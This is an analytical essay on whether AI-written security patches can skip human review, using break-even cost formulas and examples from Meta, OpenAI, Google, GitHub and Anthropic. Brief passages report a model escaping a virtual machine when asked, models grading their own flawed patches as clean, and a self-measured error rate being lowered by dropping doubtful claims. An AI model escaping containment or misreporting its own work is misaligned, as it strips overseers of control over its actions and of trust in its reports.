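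One can also fix the correctness rate and solve for the harm at which early release breaks even. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) does a similar calculation for office work, using an experiment in which consultants answered a hard question with or without GPT-4. Those given GPT-4 and an overview of prompting saved 11.5 minutes on average compared with those without GPT-4, but their error rate was 24.5 percentage points higher. Dividing 11.5 minutes by 0.245 gives 47 minutes, so the assistance saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes. For the moderate-risk patch at a correctness rate of 67%, early release pays if a wrong patch does less than $51,000 of harm.

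### Mitigating the flaw while the review runs

The project often has a third option, which is to switch off the vulnerable feature, restrict it to trusted networks or block the known attack at a firewall, and then review the patch at its normal pace. If such a mitigation removes 90% of the exposure in the case under attack, V falls from $200,000 to $20,000 a day and the break-even rate rises from 17% to 67%. An agent with a correctness rate of 67% would have been well above the old threshold but only meets the new one, so the project can wait for review.

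The 67% assumes that the mitigation stays on until the review is finished, even if the patch goes out early. Suppose instead that the project lifts it on the day of release. With m for the share of exposure the mitigation removes, the break-even rate becomes

(cH + mVT) / (cH + VT)

which is 92% here. An unreviewed patch that is right two times in three is a poor replacement for a firewall rule that works nine times in ten.

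Mitigations also cost money. If the switched-off feature earns $50,000 a day, lifting the mitigation two days early saves $100,000, which lowers the required correctness rate from 92% to 71%. Beattie and colleagues left the option of disabling a service out of their model, arguing that anyone who can do without the service when an update appears should probably not be running it, or should run it where a break-in isn't critical. That seems too strict, since many companies can do without a feature for two days but not for a year.

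The 90% needs testing before anyone relies on it. Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw disclosed in April 2026, let an ordinary user gain full control of a machine. According to a summary on the blog Schneier on Security, the attack used a system call that neither the default system-call filter nor the strictest standard security profile in Kubernetes, which runs programs in isolated containers, blocked. Administrators had to write their own filter. A team that trusted the defaults would have estimated V at a tenth of its real value. Running the PoC against the mitigated system takes minutes and would have exposed the mistake.

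### Wrong patches that leave the flaw open

The formula treats all wrong patches alike, although a patch that closes the flaw and breaks something else does protect users during the T days. Let b be the share of patches that close the flaw but break something, with harm B, and let o be the share that leave it open, with further harm F. If reviewers catch both kinds equally well, releasing pays when

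(q + b)VT > c(bB + oF)

The same correctness rate can lead to opposite decisions, depending on how the wrong patches fail. In the moderate-risk case with 67% of patches correct, if the wrong patches all leave the flaw open and F is $100,000, early release loses $13,000 on average, as before. If they all close the flaw but break a feature, at a cost of $20,000 each, early release gains about $15,000.

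A bigger problem is that F depends on V. When a patch leaves the flaw open, most of the further harm comes from continued exposure, which lasts until somebody notices. If that happens L days after the review would have ended, F is roughly V × L. The $100,000 harm in the case under attack therefore covers only half a day of exposure. The break-even rate rises from 17% to 67% if L is five days, and to 92% if L is thirty.

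When every wrong patch leaves the flaw open, V drops out of the rule altogether:

q / (1 − q) > cL / T

An attack in progress increases the harm from waiting for review, but it increases the harm from an unnoticed hole by the same factor. If 67% of patches are correct and a two-day review catches 80% of the wrong ones, releasing without review does less harm only if somebody would notice an incomplete patch within about five days of when the review would have ended. If incomplete patches last six months, as Li and Paxson found was typical for human-written ones, the correctness rate has to be above 98.6%.

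Anyone who releases a patch early because of an attack should keep looking for flaws in it afterwards by watching the logs, fuzzing the patched program and leaving the bug report open. The best argument for releasing early in that situation is that if the patch fails, the live attack may quickly reveal it.

Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) quotes the Northwestern researchers as calling a patch that only blocks the path to the crash "strictly worse than no fix at all". That claim is too strong if the patch stops an attack already under way.

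### Releasing first and reviewing afterwards

If a project can undo a patch quickly, it can release today and still have somebody read the code. The review then takes place on the same day as it would have otherwise, and it catches the same wrong patches. The only additional harm from releasing early is whatever a wrong patch does before the review ends, apart from the exposure already counted. Calling that h, the break-even rate is

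h / (h + VT)

If h is $10,000 in the moderate-risk case, the break-even rate is 33% instead of 80%. It no longer depends on the catch rate, because the reviewer is equally good either way.

This is a large improvement, but only if somebody reviews the patch on time, even though it is already out and the pressure to review it has gone. Undoing the patch also has to undo the harm, which is realistic for a website on the project's own servers but much less so for software that users have downloaded. Restoring the old version doesn't bring back deleted data or stolen passwords, and it can't hide the flaw again once attackers have read the patch. If the patch closed the flaw but broke something, restoring the old version also reopens the flaw.

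Releasing without review can be justified even when a mistake would do harm that nobody can undo, if the error rate is low enough. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) retracts an earlier version's claim that a lower error rate could never justify letting an AI system publish without a person, because that would be true only if a mistake did infinite harm. If a wrong release does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrong review, an error rate 10,000 times lower gives the same expected harm. Even deletion does finite harm, and the amount depends on backups and on what compensation is possible.

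The paper still requires a person to carry the final responsibility, whatever the expected cost. One practical reason is that the system being considered for permission to publish often measures its own error rate, and it can lower that rate by dropping doubtful claims without behaving any better. Having past patches labelled independently answers this objection. The argument about responsibility is separate, and a company can accept it by having a named person approve the release policy instead of each patch.

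### Review time, queues and false alarms

A review also costs money. If it costs k, the break-even rate becomes

(cH − k) / (cH + VT)

The cost of an hour of a developer's time barely changes the break-even rate when H is $100,000, but spending that hour on one patch also delays every other patch in the queue. Suppose ten other security patches are waiting, each with an exposure cost of $10,000 a day, and the only reviewer has five hours a day for reviews. Spending one of those hours on this patch delays each of the others by a fifth of a day, or two days in total, at a cost of $20,000. With k at $20,000, the break-even rate in the moderate-risk case falls from 80% to 60%. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues more generally that requiring a person to read every line limits the output of AI agents to what people can review.

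The basic formula leaves out correct patches that reviewers reject, which Shen and colleagues call false alarms. If reviewers reject a share f of correct patches and a replacement takes D days, a correct patch waits T + fD days on average. In METR's study, maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches that their projects had once merged. At that rate, if a replacement takes five days, a two-day review becomes a wait of 3.6 days and the break-even rate in the moderate-risk case falls to 69%.

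The catch rate may also depend on what reviewers believe about the agent. *Counting the Bandages* simulated reviews in which AI reviewers checked AI drafts with a true error rate of 30%. Reviewers told that the rate was 3% looked things up less often and let more errors through. People may well react the same way, in which case advertising an agent's high correctness rate would lower its human reviewers' catch rate.

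How much a shorter wait helps users depends on when they install the patch. In the model in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), installation causes most of the delay, 8.5% of systems are still exploitable after a year, and writing patches faster helps less than installing them faster. Skipping a two-day review therefore removes only a small share of the total exposure, but it still spares every owner two days if each installs the patch a fixed time after its release. By contrast, a company that updates on the first of each month gains nothing from receiving a patch on the 10th instead of the 12th, but gains a month if the patch arrives on the 31st instead of the 2nd.

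### One mistake on many systems

The formula applies to one patch at a time. When many systems depend on the same agent, they can all fail together, and the average does not show this risk.

The patches for Copy Fail show that models from competing companies can make the same mistake. The kernel maintainers' first fix contained an off-by-one error, which they corrected in the next change. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique that draws on figures in 1Password's paper, 129 of 400 patches by GPT-5.5 and 119 of 383 by Claude, almost a third of each, contained that error too. The error can be found by comparing the rewritten code with the corrected fix, so the count doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

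Suppose 100 products contain the same vulnerable code and each repairs it with an agent that is right 80% of the time. On average, 20 products get a wrong patch, whether or not the agents' mistakes are independent. If the mistakes are independent, the number is usually about 20 and hardly ever more than 30. If all the agents make the same mistake or none does, there is an 80% chance that every patch is right and a 20% chance that all 100 are wrong.

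The average cost is the same only if 100 simultaneous failures cost 100 times as much as one. They probably cost more, because everyone needs the same specialists at once and customers cannot switch to a product that still works. If each failure costs twice as much when they all happen together, H is effectively $200,000 in the moderate-risk case and the break-even rate rises from 80% to 89%.

People can cause such failures too. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a May 2026 message to a security mailing list, warns that simple patches which look good can hide serious flaws. Its example is a change that the Linux distribution Debian made to the encryption library OpenSSL in September 2006. The change removed nearly all the randomness from the keys the library generated, and Debian did not correct it until May 2008. Systems based on Debian inherited the fault. Installing the corrected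 library did not fix keys made with the faulty one, so people had to replace those as well.

Shared patches also distort measurement. Beattie and colleagues noticed that Linux and BSD vendors often shipped the same fix, so one bad patch could count a dozen times and make patches look worse than they were, or one good patch could make them look better. They therefore counted each entry in the vulnerability catalogue once, however many vendors it involved.

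The average harm, H, is hard to estimate when a few failures cause most of it. Suppose 99% of wrong patches cost $10,000 each and 1% cost $10 million. H is then about $110,000, and with a two-day wait at $10,000 a day, the break-even rate is 81%. A project that has recorded 50 wrong patches has a 61% chance of never having seen an expensive one. In that case it would estimate H at $10,000 and the break-even rate at 29%, and it would release patches that it should hold back. Estimates of H therefore need to include disasters at other companies as well as the project's own history. A firm that could not survive a $10 million loss also has reason to require a correctness rate above break-even, because later gains can't help it once it is bankrupt.

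Ranges are safer than single numbers for the other inputs too. *Risks of ignoring uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (2024) simulated a repair tool that fixes 70% of the faults it receives, combined with a classifier that first has to find them. Together they fixed between 5% and 70% of faults, depending on the classifier. In the moderate-risk case, if V could be anywhere from $2,000 to $50,000 a day, the break-even rate could be anywhere from 95% down to 44%. A correctness rate of 67% falls within that range, so it doesn't show whether releasing without review pays. The project would learn more from finding out whether attackers are using the flaw than from testing its agent again.

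### Published models and thresholds

Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* models vulnerability discovery at a rate that changes over time, with a cluster shortly after a product's release. It adds the losses from attacks to the cost of developing and verifying the patch, and finds the release time with the lowest total, which is not always the earliest.

*Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies* (2012), by Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, weighs confidentiality against availability. It finds that military organisations, which care relatively little about cost, tend to patch their networks as soon as a patch arrives. On users' own machines, where unscheduled patching is expensive, both military and financial organisations do better to wait. Different organisations can therefore have good reasons to treat the same patch differently, as the break-even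 formula also implies. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) calculates costs by multiplying patching hours by an hourly rate and a complexity factor, then adding downtime based on the system's value and the length of the outage. The same method can be used to estimate H for a patch that has to be withdrawn.

None of these models gives a correctness rate above which a machine-written patch may skip review. The most detailed working thresholds come from Meta, which Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe. Meta's system, RADAR, decides which code changes can go live without a person reading them. A trained model scores each change for the risk that it will cause a production incident, and the change qualifies only if its score is low enough:

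| Source of the change | Usual limit on the risk score |
|---|---|
| Human author | safest 5% of changes |
| AI, for a type of task without an established safety record | safest 20% |
| AI, for an approved type of task with a strong safety record | safest 50% |

A language model then reads the change. It must rate its confidence at least 8 out of 10 and find no sign of risk. For Meta's own AI coding tool, each type of task also needs a 60-day record with no production incidents and few reversals, and a daily cap limits how many changes can go live. Approved changes wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them. Open-source code and code subject to financial controls are excluded.

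RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and put 332,000 of them live. Developers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Since the system selects changes that look safe, this comparison can't show that skipping review is harmless. A footnote offers more relevant evidence. Experts examined all the incidents that did occur and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none. If that is right, c was close to zero for those changes, and review would only have delayed them. But this is weaker evidence than planting wrong changes in the review queue would provide, because the experts were judging their own company's system in hindsight.

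Meta's thresholds don't transfer directly to security patches. "The safest 50%" is a rank, so it admits half of all changes even if the code as a whole becomes riskier. RADAR also works mostly because H is low for routine maintenance, such as removing unused code, whereas the reason to release a security patch early is that V is high. Its language model also counts added defensive checks as a sign of safety, but the null check in `finish` that omitted records without a comment from the total was such a check, and so was the patch that broke PHP's `range()`.

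### Whether an unreviewed patch has negative expected value

TechRadar quotes the August version of 1Password's study as calling the expected value of an unreviewed machine-written patch "a net-negative by a considerable margin". Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet also conclude in the paper, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, that highly automated repair is more likely to do damage or hide a flaw than to fix it. That conclusion fits their data, in which 26% of patches were clean, but whether the expected value is negative also depends on the costs.

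At a correctness rate of 26%, early release loses money in three of the four cases above. In the fourth, where the software is under attack, it gains about $45,000 on average if a wrong patch does only $100,000 of further harm.

That condition is doubtful for these patches, because 51.5% of them left the original flaw open, and the harm then grows with every day that nobody notices. The 48.4% that closed it include patches that changed behaviour or added another flaw. Under the rule for the two kinds of wrong patch, with a two-day review and a catch rate of 80%, releasing without review is better only if people notice an incomplete patch within about 2.3 days after the review would have ended. This ignores the harm from changed behaviour and new flaws, so the real limit is shorter. 1Password's claim is therefore probably right for difficult flaws in software that nobody keeps testing after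 release. It is wrong as a general rule, because for an agent that is right 80% of the time on compact fixes, the limit is about ten days even if all its wrong patches leave the flaw open.

The 26% is also uncertain. The two models that wrote the patches also graded them, and according to flyingpenguin, their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. The graders missed the off-by-one error in 224 of the 248 patches that had it. Counting those patches would raise the share that introduced a new flaw from 4.5% to about 8%, and if the graders had passed all of them as clean, the clean share would fall to 22%. These mistakes make the patches look better than they were, so correcting them supports 1Password's conclusion, although graders this unreliable may also have rejected good patches. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises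 the study's arithmetic and its neglect of earlier research, but doesn't offer a better rate.

However, the 26% is a share of all attempts, so it probably understates the rate among plausible patches. The study also did not measure c, the share of wrong patches that reviewers would have caught, which matters as much as q in deciding whether review is necessary. Difficult flaws are hard for reviewers too. If reviewers caught only a third of the wrong patches, the exposure needed to justify early release at 26% would fall from 2.3 times H to just under H.

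## Deciding which patches may go out without review

The break-even formula handles one patch at a time, and someone has to estimate the costs first. A team that receives several patches a week, perhaps during an attack, should decide as much as it can in advance. It can sort patches into a few classes, decide what evidence each class needs, and write down when a person must review a patch.

### Sorting the patches

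The most important factor is how easily the team can undo a patch, because that determines whether reviewing it after release is good enough. Evidence of attack matters nearly as much, since it can raise the expected harm from each day of waiting several hundredfold.

The type of flaw determines which correctness rate to use. The number of systems that run the code and the number of other functions that depend on it mainly affect how much harm a mistake does.

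Severity is of limited help in deciding which patches can skip review, because a severe flaw raises the risk of both waiting and releasing an incomplete patch. It is more useful for choosing which patch a reviewer reads first. The model that found a flaw also shouldn't rate its severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that uses the model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in widely used software. People, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws in open-source projects that the model had rated high or critical. They agreed with that rating for 1,094 (62%), and found that 165 were not real flaws, so patching those could only do harm.

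These considerations lead to four classes:

| Patch | When a person reads it | Correctness rate needed to release it first |
|---|---|---|
| Changes access control, encryption, stored data, tests, or the scripts that build and release the software | before release | no rate is enough |
| Runs only on the team's own servers, and the team can undo it in minutes | after release, within the usual review time | above h / (h + VT) |
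| Goes to users whom attackers are already targeting, and no mitigation works | after release, as soon as possible | above cH / (cH + VT) |
| Goes to users, with no sign of attack | before release | above cH / (cH + VT), which is usually out of reach |

As before, V is the expected daily loss while the flaw is open, T is the number of days review takes, c is the catch rate, H is the further harm from a wrong patch, and h is the harm it causes before a later review ends. The rate to compare with the threshold is the lower end of the 95% interval for that type of flaw, measured on patches that passed the same checks.

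For a patch that the team can undo, a small sample may be enough. If the threshold is 33%, ten past patches with eight correct are enough, because the interval starts at 49%. The rarely attacked flaw in the earlier examples had a break-even rate of 98.8%. A team would need more than 300 past patches, all correct, for the interval to start that high.

The first class exists because mistakes in that code are hard to notice and often impossible to undo. Meta has a similar restriction in RADAR, its system for automatically approving low-risk changes. Adams and colleagues explain that RADAR excludes runbooks (instructions for a recurring task) whose names contain words such as "test", so that nobody automates changes to the test infrastructure without human oversight.

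### The evidence for each patch

A correctness rate describes past patches, so each new patch also needs evidence that it is comparable to them. One requirement is that the PoC triggers the flaw the patch is supposed to fix. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* reports that in an early run, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. Human reviewers found that 20 of them used a previously unknown flaw instead of the one assigned. A patch tested only against such an exploit might fix the wrong flaw and leave the reported one open. OpenAI has since added an independent check that each exploit uses the right flaw.

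The final tests should run on a fresh copy of the code, on a machine that the agent has never controlled. A virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, may not be enough to keep the agent away from the tests. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* mentions an experiment where the company asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, and the model did so three times.

Each patch should also fix only one flaw. *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (GitHub, 2026) describes how a user can assign several security alerts to GitHub's Agentic Autofix, which fixes them together in one pull request. This is convenient for a reviewer, but if nobody has read the fixes and one is wrong, reverting the pull request reopens the other flaws too.

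A vendor's published success rate can't replace any of this evidence. It may still be a useful starting point if the vendor can answer the questions Help Net Security suggests, such as how the vendor counted timeouts and what it told the agent in the prompt about building the code.

### What sends a patch back, and what suspends the rule

A patch that meets the threshold should still go to a person if any of these things happen:

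- A check fails, doesn't finish, or gives different results when repeated.
- The patch removes or moves an existing safeguard, or deletes a feature.
- The PoC is missing, or nobody has confirmed which flaw it uses.
- An AI reviewer supplies a script that demonstrates a fault.
- The patch changes files that have no clear connection with the flaw.

Ordinary code can apply most of these conditions, which is safer than letting a model decide. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes a design in which several AI reviewers report problems, each with a severity and a confidence score, and a conventional program decides whether the change may go ahead without human review. An overconfident model can still miss a problem, but it can't override the conditions.

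If the model, prompt or checks change, the team should suspend the rule for every patch until it has measured the correctness rate again. It should also suspend the rule when later reviews fall behind, because the threshold for patches on the team's own servers assumes that somebody reviews those patches on time. The same applies if a single mistake causes harm that nobody can undo, since the estimate of harm was probably too low.

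A team needs to set a limit on ordinary mistakes in advance. Suppose it expects 90% of the patches released under its rule to be correct, and reviewers later read every one. The team could suspend the rule whenever 5 or more of the latest 20 patches are wrong. If 90% of patches are still correct, a batch of 20 will set off a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the true rate has fallen to 67%, a batch will trigger the suspension about 84% of the time.

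Before relying on such a rule, a team can run it without letting it release anything. *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the web hosting company Vercel introduced automatic approval this way. At first, an agent only labelled each change as low or high risk, while the company compared the labels with its own judgement and spent about three weeks improving the prompt. Then engineers could see the agent's reasons and mark mistakes. The agent approved low-risk changes by itself only in the last phase.

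### One patch released and one held

Suppose a company's service makes thumbnails of uploaded pictures. The program that reads the pictures doesn't check a length, and the logs show that somebody is trying to exploit this. An agent writes a patch that rejects any picture whose stated length exceeds the buffer.

The patch stops the PoC in ten out of ten runs and survives several hours of fuzzing. It passes the company's tests on a clean machine, and a thousand ordinary pictures produce the same thumbnails as before. It changes one file and removes no safeguard. The company has rehearsed restoring the old version, which takes ten minutes.

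Leaving the flaw open costs an expected $20,000 a day, and a review takes two days. If the patch is wrong, failed thumbnails will cost about $10,000 before the reviewer notices. Releasing the patch before review therefore saves money on average if its chance of being correct is above 10,000 / (10,000 + 40,000), or 20%. In the company's past cases, 54 of 60 patches for missing length checks were correct, which puts the lower end of the interval at 80%. Even at 80%, releasing the patch now saves $30,000 on average, so the company releases it and a reviewer reads it within two days. If the reviewer finds that it rejects valid pictures, the company should write a second patch instead of restoring the old version, which would reopen the flaw during an attack.

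The decision would change if the same code were a library that other companies install. If a wrong patch did $1 million of harm and reviewers caught 80% of mistakes, the threshold would rise to 95%, and the patch would have to wait for review.

The rule should hold back changes like the one reported in SC Media's *Wiz agent finds Snowflake repo flaw in code co-authored by GitHub Copilot*. The article describes a script in a code repository belonging to the data company Snowflake. Whenever somebody reported an issue on GitHub, the script automatically created a ticket in Jira, the company's task tracker. It first stored the issue's title in a variable so that the shell would treat the title as text, not as a command.

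On 18 June 2026, a change that listed Copilot Autofix as co-author replaced this with code that put the issue title directly into the script. The new code tried to neutralise dangerous characters, but GitHub inserted the title before that step ran. A single quotation mark in the title could end the quoted text, and the shell would run whatever followed. Anyone who could open an issue could run commands this way. An AI agent from the security company Wiz used the flaw to extract a Jira access token, which let it read internal engineering and security projects.

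The release rule would have held this change for two reasons, without any estimate of costs. The change removed an existing safeguard, and it altered a script that runs automatically with access to a secret, which should be treated like a build or release script. A functional test that used an ordinary title would have passed. Being able to undo the change quickly wouldn't have been enough, because restoring the old script doesn't disable a stolen token. Wiz reported the problem five days after the change, and Snowflake fixed the script that day. Snowflake also replaced the token and found no access by anyone except Wiz.

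### What the largest programmes do

Human approval of machine-written fixes predates language-model agents. In 2019, Facebook's engineers described SapFix, a tool that wrote and tested fixes for crashes in six of the company's production systems. An engineer had to approve each fix before it went live.

OpenAI placed human review at the same stage for a much larger number of patches. In October 2026 its agents searched the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 separate flaws, using about $1.2 million worth of model time. They also wrote a patch for each. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, the model was instructed to run static checks, follow the conventions of nearby code, and look for variants of the flaw that the patch might miss. Security researchers reviewed every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending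 anything to the kernel's maintainers.

Reading 948 patches at an hour each would take one person about 24 working weeks. OpenAI can pay for that, but most open-source projects can't. By the time it published the results, OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports and patches, starting with those for the most serious flaws.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme that pays for this work in other projects. Engineers from Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to find flaws and write patches. They confirm each flaw by hand before reporting it, and the maintainers decide which patches to accept. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits said the patches worked and "only needed minor tweaks". Under a rule that skips review, those patches would have gone out without the tweaks.

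Google is closest to dropping one of its reviews. In October 2025, human researchers checked every patch from its agent CodeMender before submitting it to an open-source project (Google DeepMind, 2025). In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source software. Google engineers still review the patches, but only "as a temporary measure during this beta phase" (Kilian and Ingram, *From Finding to Fixing*, 2026).

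The patches are for memory flaws in C and C++ code, and each must compile, stop the crash and pass the functional tests. In Team Atlanta's test of agents on planted flaws, about a fifth of the best agent's patches that passed similar checks were wrong. If Google ends its review, each project's maintainers will still receive patches as proposals, but they will have to catch the mistakes that Google's engineers catch now. Projects can opt out, and Google sends no patches to those that restrict AI-written code.

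GitHub leaves the review of machine-written patches entirely to its customers. Its Agentic Autofix looks through the code, writes a fix and opens a pull request. It also runs the project's tests and repeats the scan that raised the alert. GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* warns that the agent repeats only the standard set of searches in CodeQL, GitHub's code-scanning tool. If an alert came from a customer's own search or from the extended set, the agent can't confirm that the fix resolves it. Even for standard alerts, a clean scan shows only that the code no longer matches a known bad pattern.

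Anthropic's Glasswing has mostly sent maintainers reports of flaws. By May 2026 it had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws in open-source projects, and the projects had patched 75 of them. These patches took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code were faster, and patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a separate Anthropic product. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that many partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches, and that Anthropic is discussing how to get many more of them reviewed.

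### Who releases code that nobody has read

Some companies release AI-written code without a person reading it, but mostly for ordinary changes. Meta does so for approved types of routine work, and runs a separate automatic evaluation on every AI-written change. At Vercel, 58% of the pull requests in its largest repository are merged without human review, though that figure isn't limited to AI-written changes.

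StrongDM, a security software company, goes furthest. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) gives its rule: "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People write specifications and scenarios, and agents write and test code until it satisfies them. Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration, describes StrongDM's team as one where no human even looks at the code. The rule has no exception for security fixes, so StrongDM presumably releases those unread too.

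With this approach, people write down what the code should do instead of reading it. This may work well if the scenarios are thorough and the agents can't see them. The scenarios would then serve the same purpose as the held-out tests that Smith and colleagues used to find overfitted patches. But a scenario that covers only normal use would miss an attack like the one on Snowflake's script.

OpenAI, Google, GitHub and GitLab all leave the final decision on security patches for other people's software to a person. GitLab's tool updates third-party libraries that contain known flaws and adapts the customer's code to the new versions. If the tests still fail, the tool stops and reports what it found. GitLab (2026) promises that the tool "never merges on its own".

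That doesn't guarantee that anybody reads the patch. A customer can approve a pull request because the tests passed, or let another program approve it. Unread security patches are therefore probably already in use, although no vendor's policy calls for them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives some idea of the scale. Since March, people had marked more than 70,000 findings from its security tool as fixed, while software had judged over 500,000 others to be fixed. Automatic judgements thus outnumber human ones by about seven to one, though we can't tell from the second figure who wrote or read the fixes.

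### Who answers for a bad patch

Three parties could be responsible when a machine-written patch does harm: the vendor of the tool, the team that merged the patch, and whoever switched the tool on. Marcelo Oliveira, a vice president at GitHub, said in Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI* that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, and that customers decide what to merge, as with any other change.

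This division leaves most of the practical burden on the customer. GitHub's documentation describes Agentic Autofix as working on a "best-effort basis" and doesn't guarantee the quality of fixes for alerts from other companies' tools. In the Snowflake case, Snowflake itself repaired the script, replaced the token and checked for intruders.

It can also be hard to say who switched the tool on. GitHub's older Copilot Autofix, which suggests a fix for a person to apply, is on by default in every repository that uses CodeQL. Administrators can turn it off, but they may never have chosen to use it. The newer agent starts work when a person or a program assigns it an alert.

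If no one reviews a patch, no reviewer can be held responsible for approving it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) discusses StrongDM's rule and argues that building software this way inverts how we assign responsibility for what the software does. It also describes existing regulation as unprepared for the change.

Until the law is clearer, a company can decide internally who answers for a faulty patch. The vendor should answer for its claims about the tool, including the tool's error rate and the checks the vendor ran. If a person approved the patch, that person's team should answer for the decision, but if the patch was approved under the release rule, responsibility should fall on the manager who signed the rule and so accepted the error rate for everyone. GitLab ties every automatic change to a dedicated service account, which makes the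 change easy to trace, but an account can't be held responsible for it. The record of each release should therefore also include the name of the manager who signed the rule, the model version, the checks and their results.

This leaves open what the company owes its customers. A contract with the tool's vendor may let the company recover some of its losses, but users will reasonably hold the company responsible because its name is on the software.

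### Whether review should remain the default

The case for releasing more patches automatically rests on speed. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI's agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*, OpenAI considers automated patch generation "essential" to limit the time attackers have. This supports writing patches by machine, but OpenAI still reviews them. GitLab argues in *Prepare your pipeline for AI-discovered zero-days* (2026) that teams should automate whatever fixes they can and get the rest to the right person faster. This seems sensible, since reviewers who no longer read easy patches have more time for hard ones.

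How much time skipping review would save is less clear. GitLab's *Security at machine speed. Control at every step* (2026) cites a Verizon report that put the median time to fully fix a flaw known to be under attack at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Skipping review would barely shorten that if review adds two days, but would shorten it considerably if patches wait two weeks for a reviewer.

Trail of Bits' count for Patch the Planet suggests that review of finished patches isn't the main delay. In early November 2026, it listed 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Projects had accepted patches for 472 of them, another 207 had patches awaiting acceptance, and the remaining 1,376, two thirds of the total, had no patch yet. Merging all the waiting patches immediately would have helped with only a tenth of the issues. Supporters of automation can reply that the 1,376 have no patch because engineers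 spend so much time on each one, but the count doesn't show whether that's the reason.

People who want to keep human review point to what reviewers know about a project. Wiz concluded from the Snowflake case that AI assistants often lack the history of why a project uses a certain pattern. A maintainer in Patch the Planet complained that other AI-generated reports were usually right that a bug existed but almost always wrong about the project's security model. An agent that made the same mistake could write a patch that passes every test but protects the wrong thing.

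Glasswing also shows how many findings human checking removes. VulnCheck (2026) counted 26,153 findings by late July, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public list. Of the listed findings, 202 were fixed and 245 withdrawn. An automatic system might have written and released patches for some of the withdrawn findings, though these counts cover reports of flaws and don't measure how often patches are wrong.

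Oliveira suggests a test both sides could accept. A team should expand automatic repair when it has reduced exposure to serious flaws without breaking too much else, and should count verified fixes separately from alerts that someone only suppressed or reclassified. GitHub's claim that customers fixed their backlog four times as fast with the previous version of Autofix doesn't meet this test, because it measures speed.

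The programmes that still review every patch could supply better evidence. Google's engineers review CodeMender's patches after they pass the automatic checks, so the share the engineers reject, and their reasons, would show what users would have received without that review. Google should publish both before it ends this temporary review.
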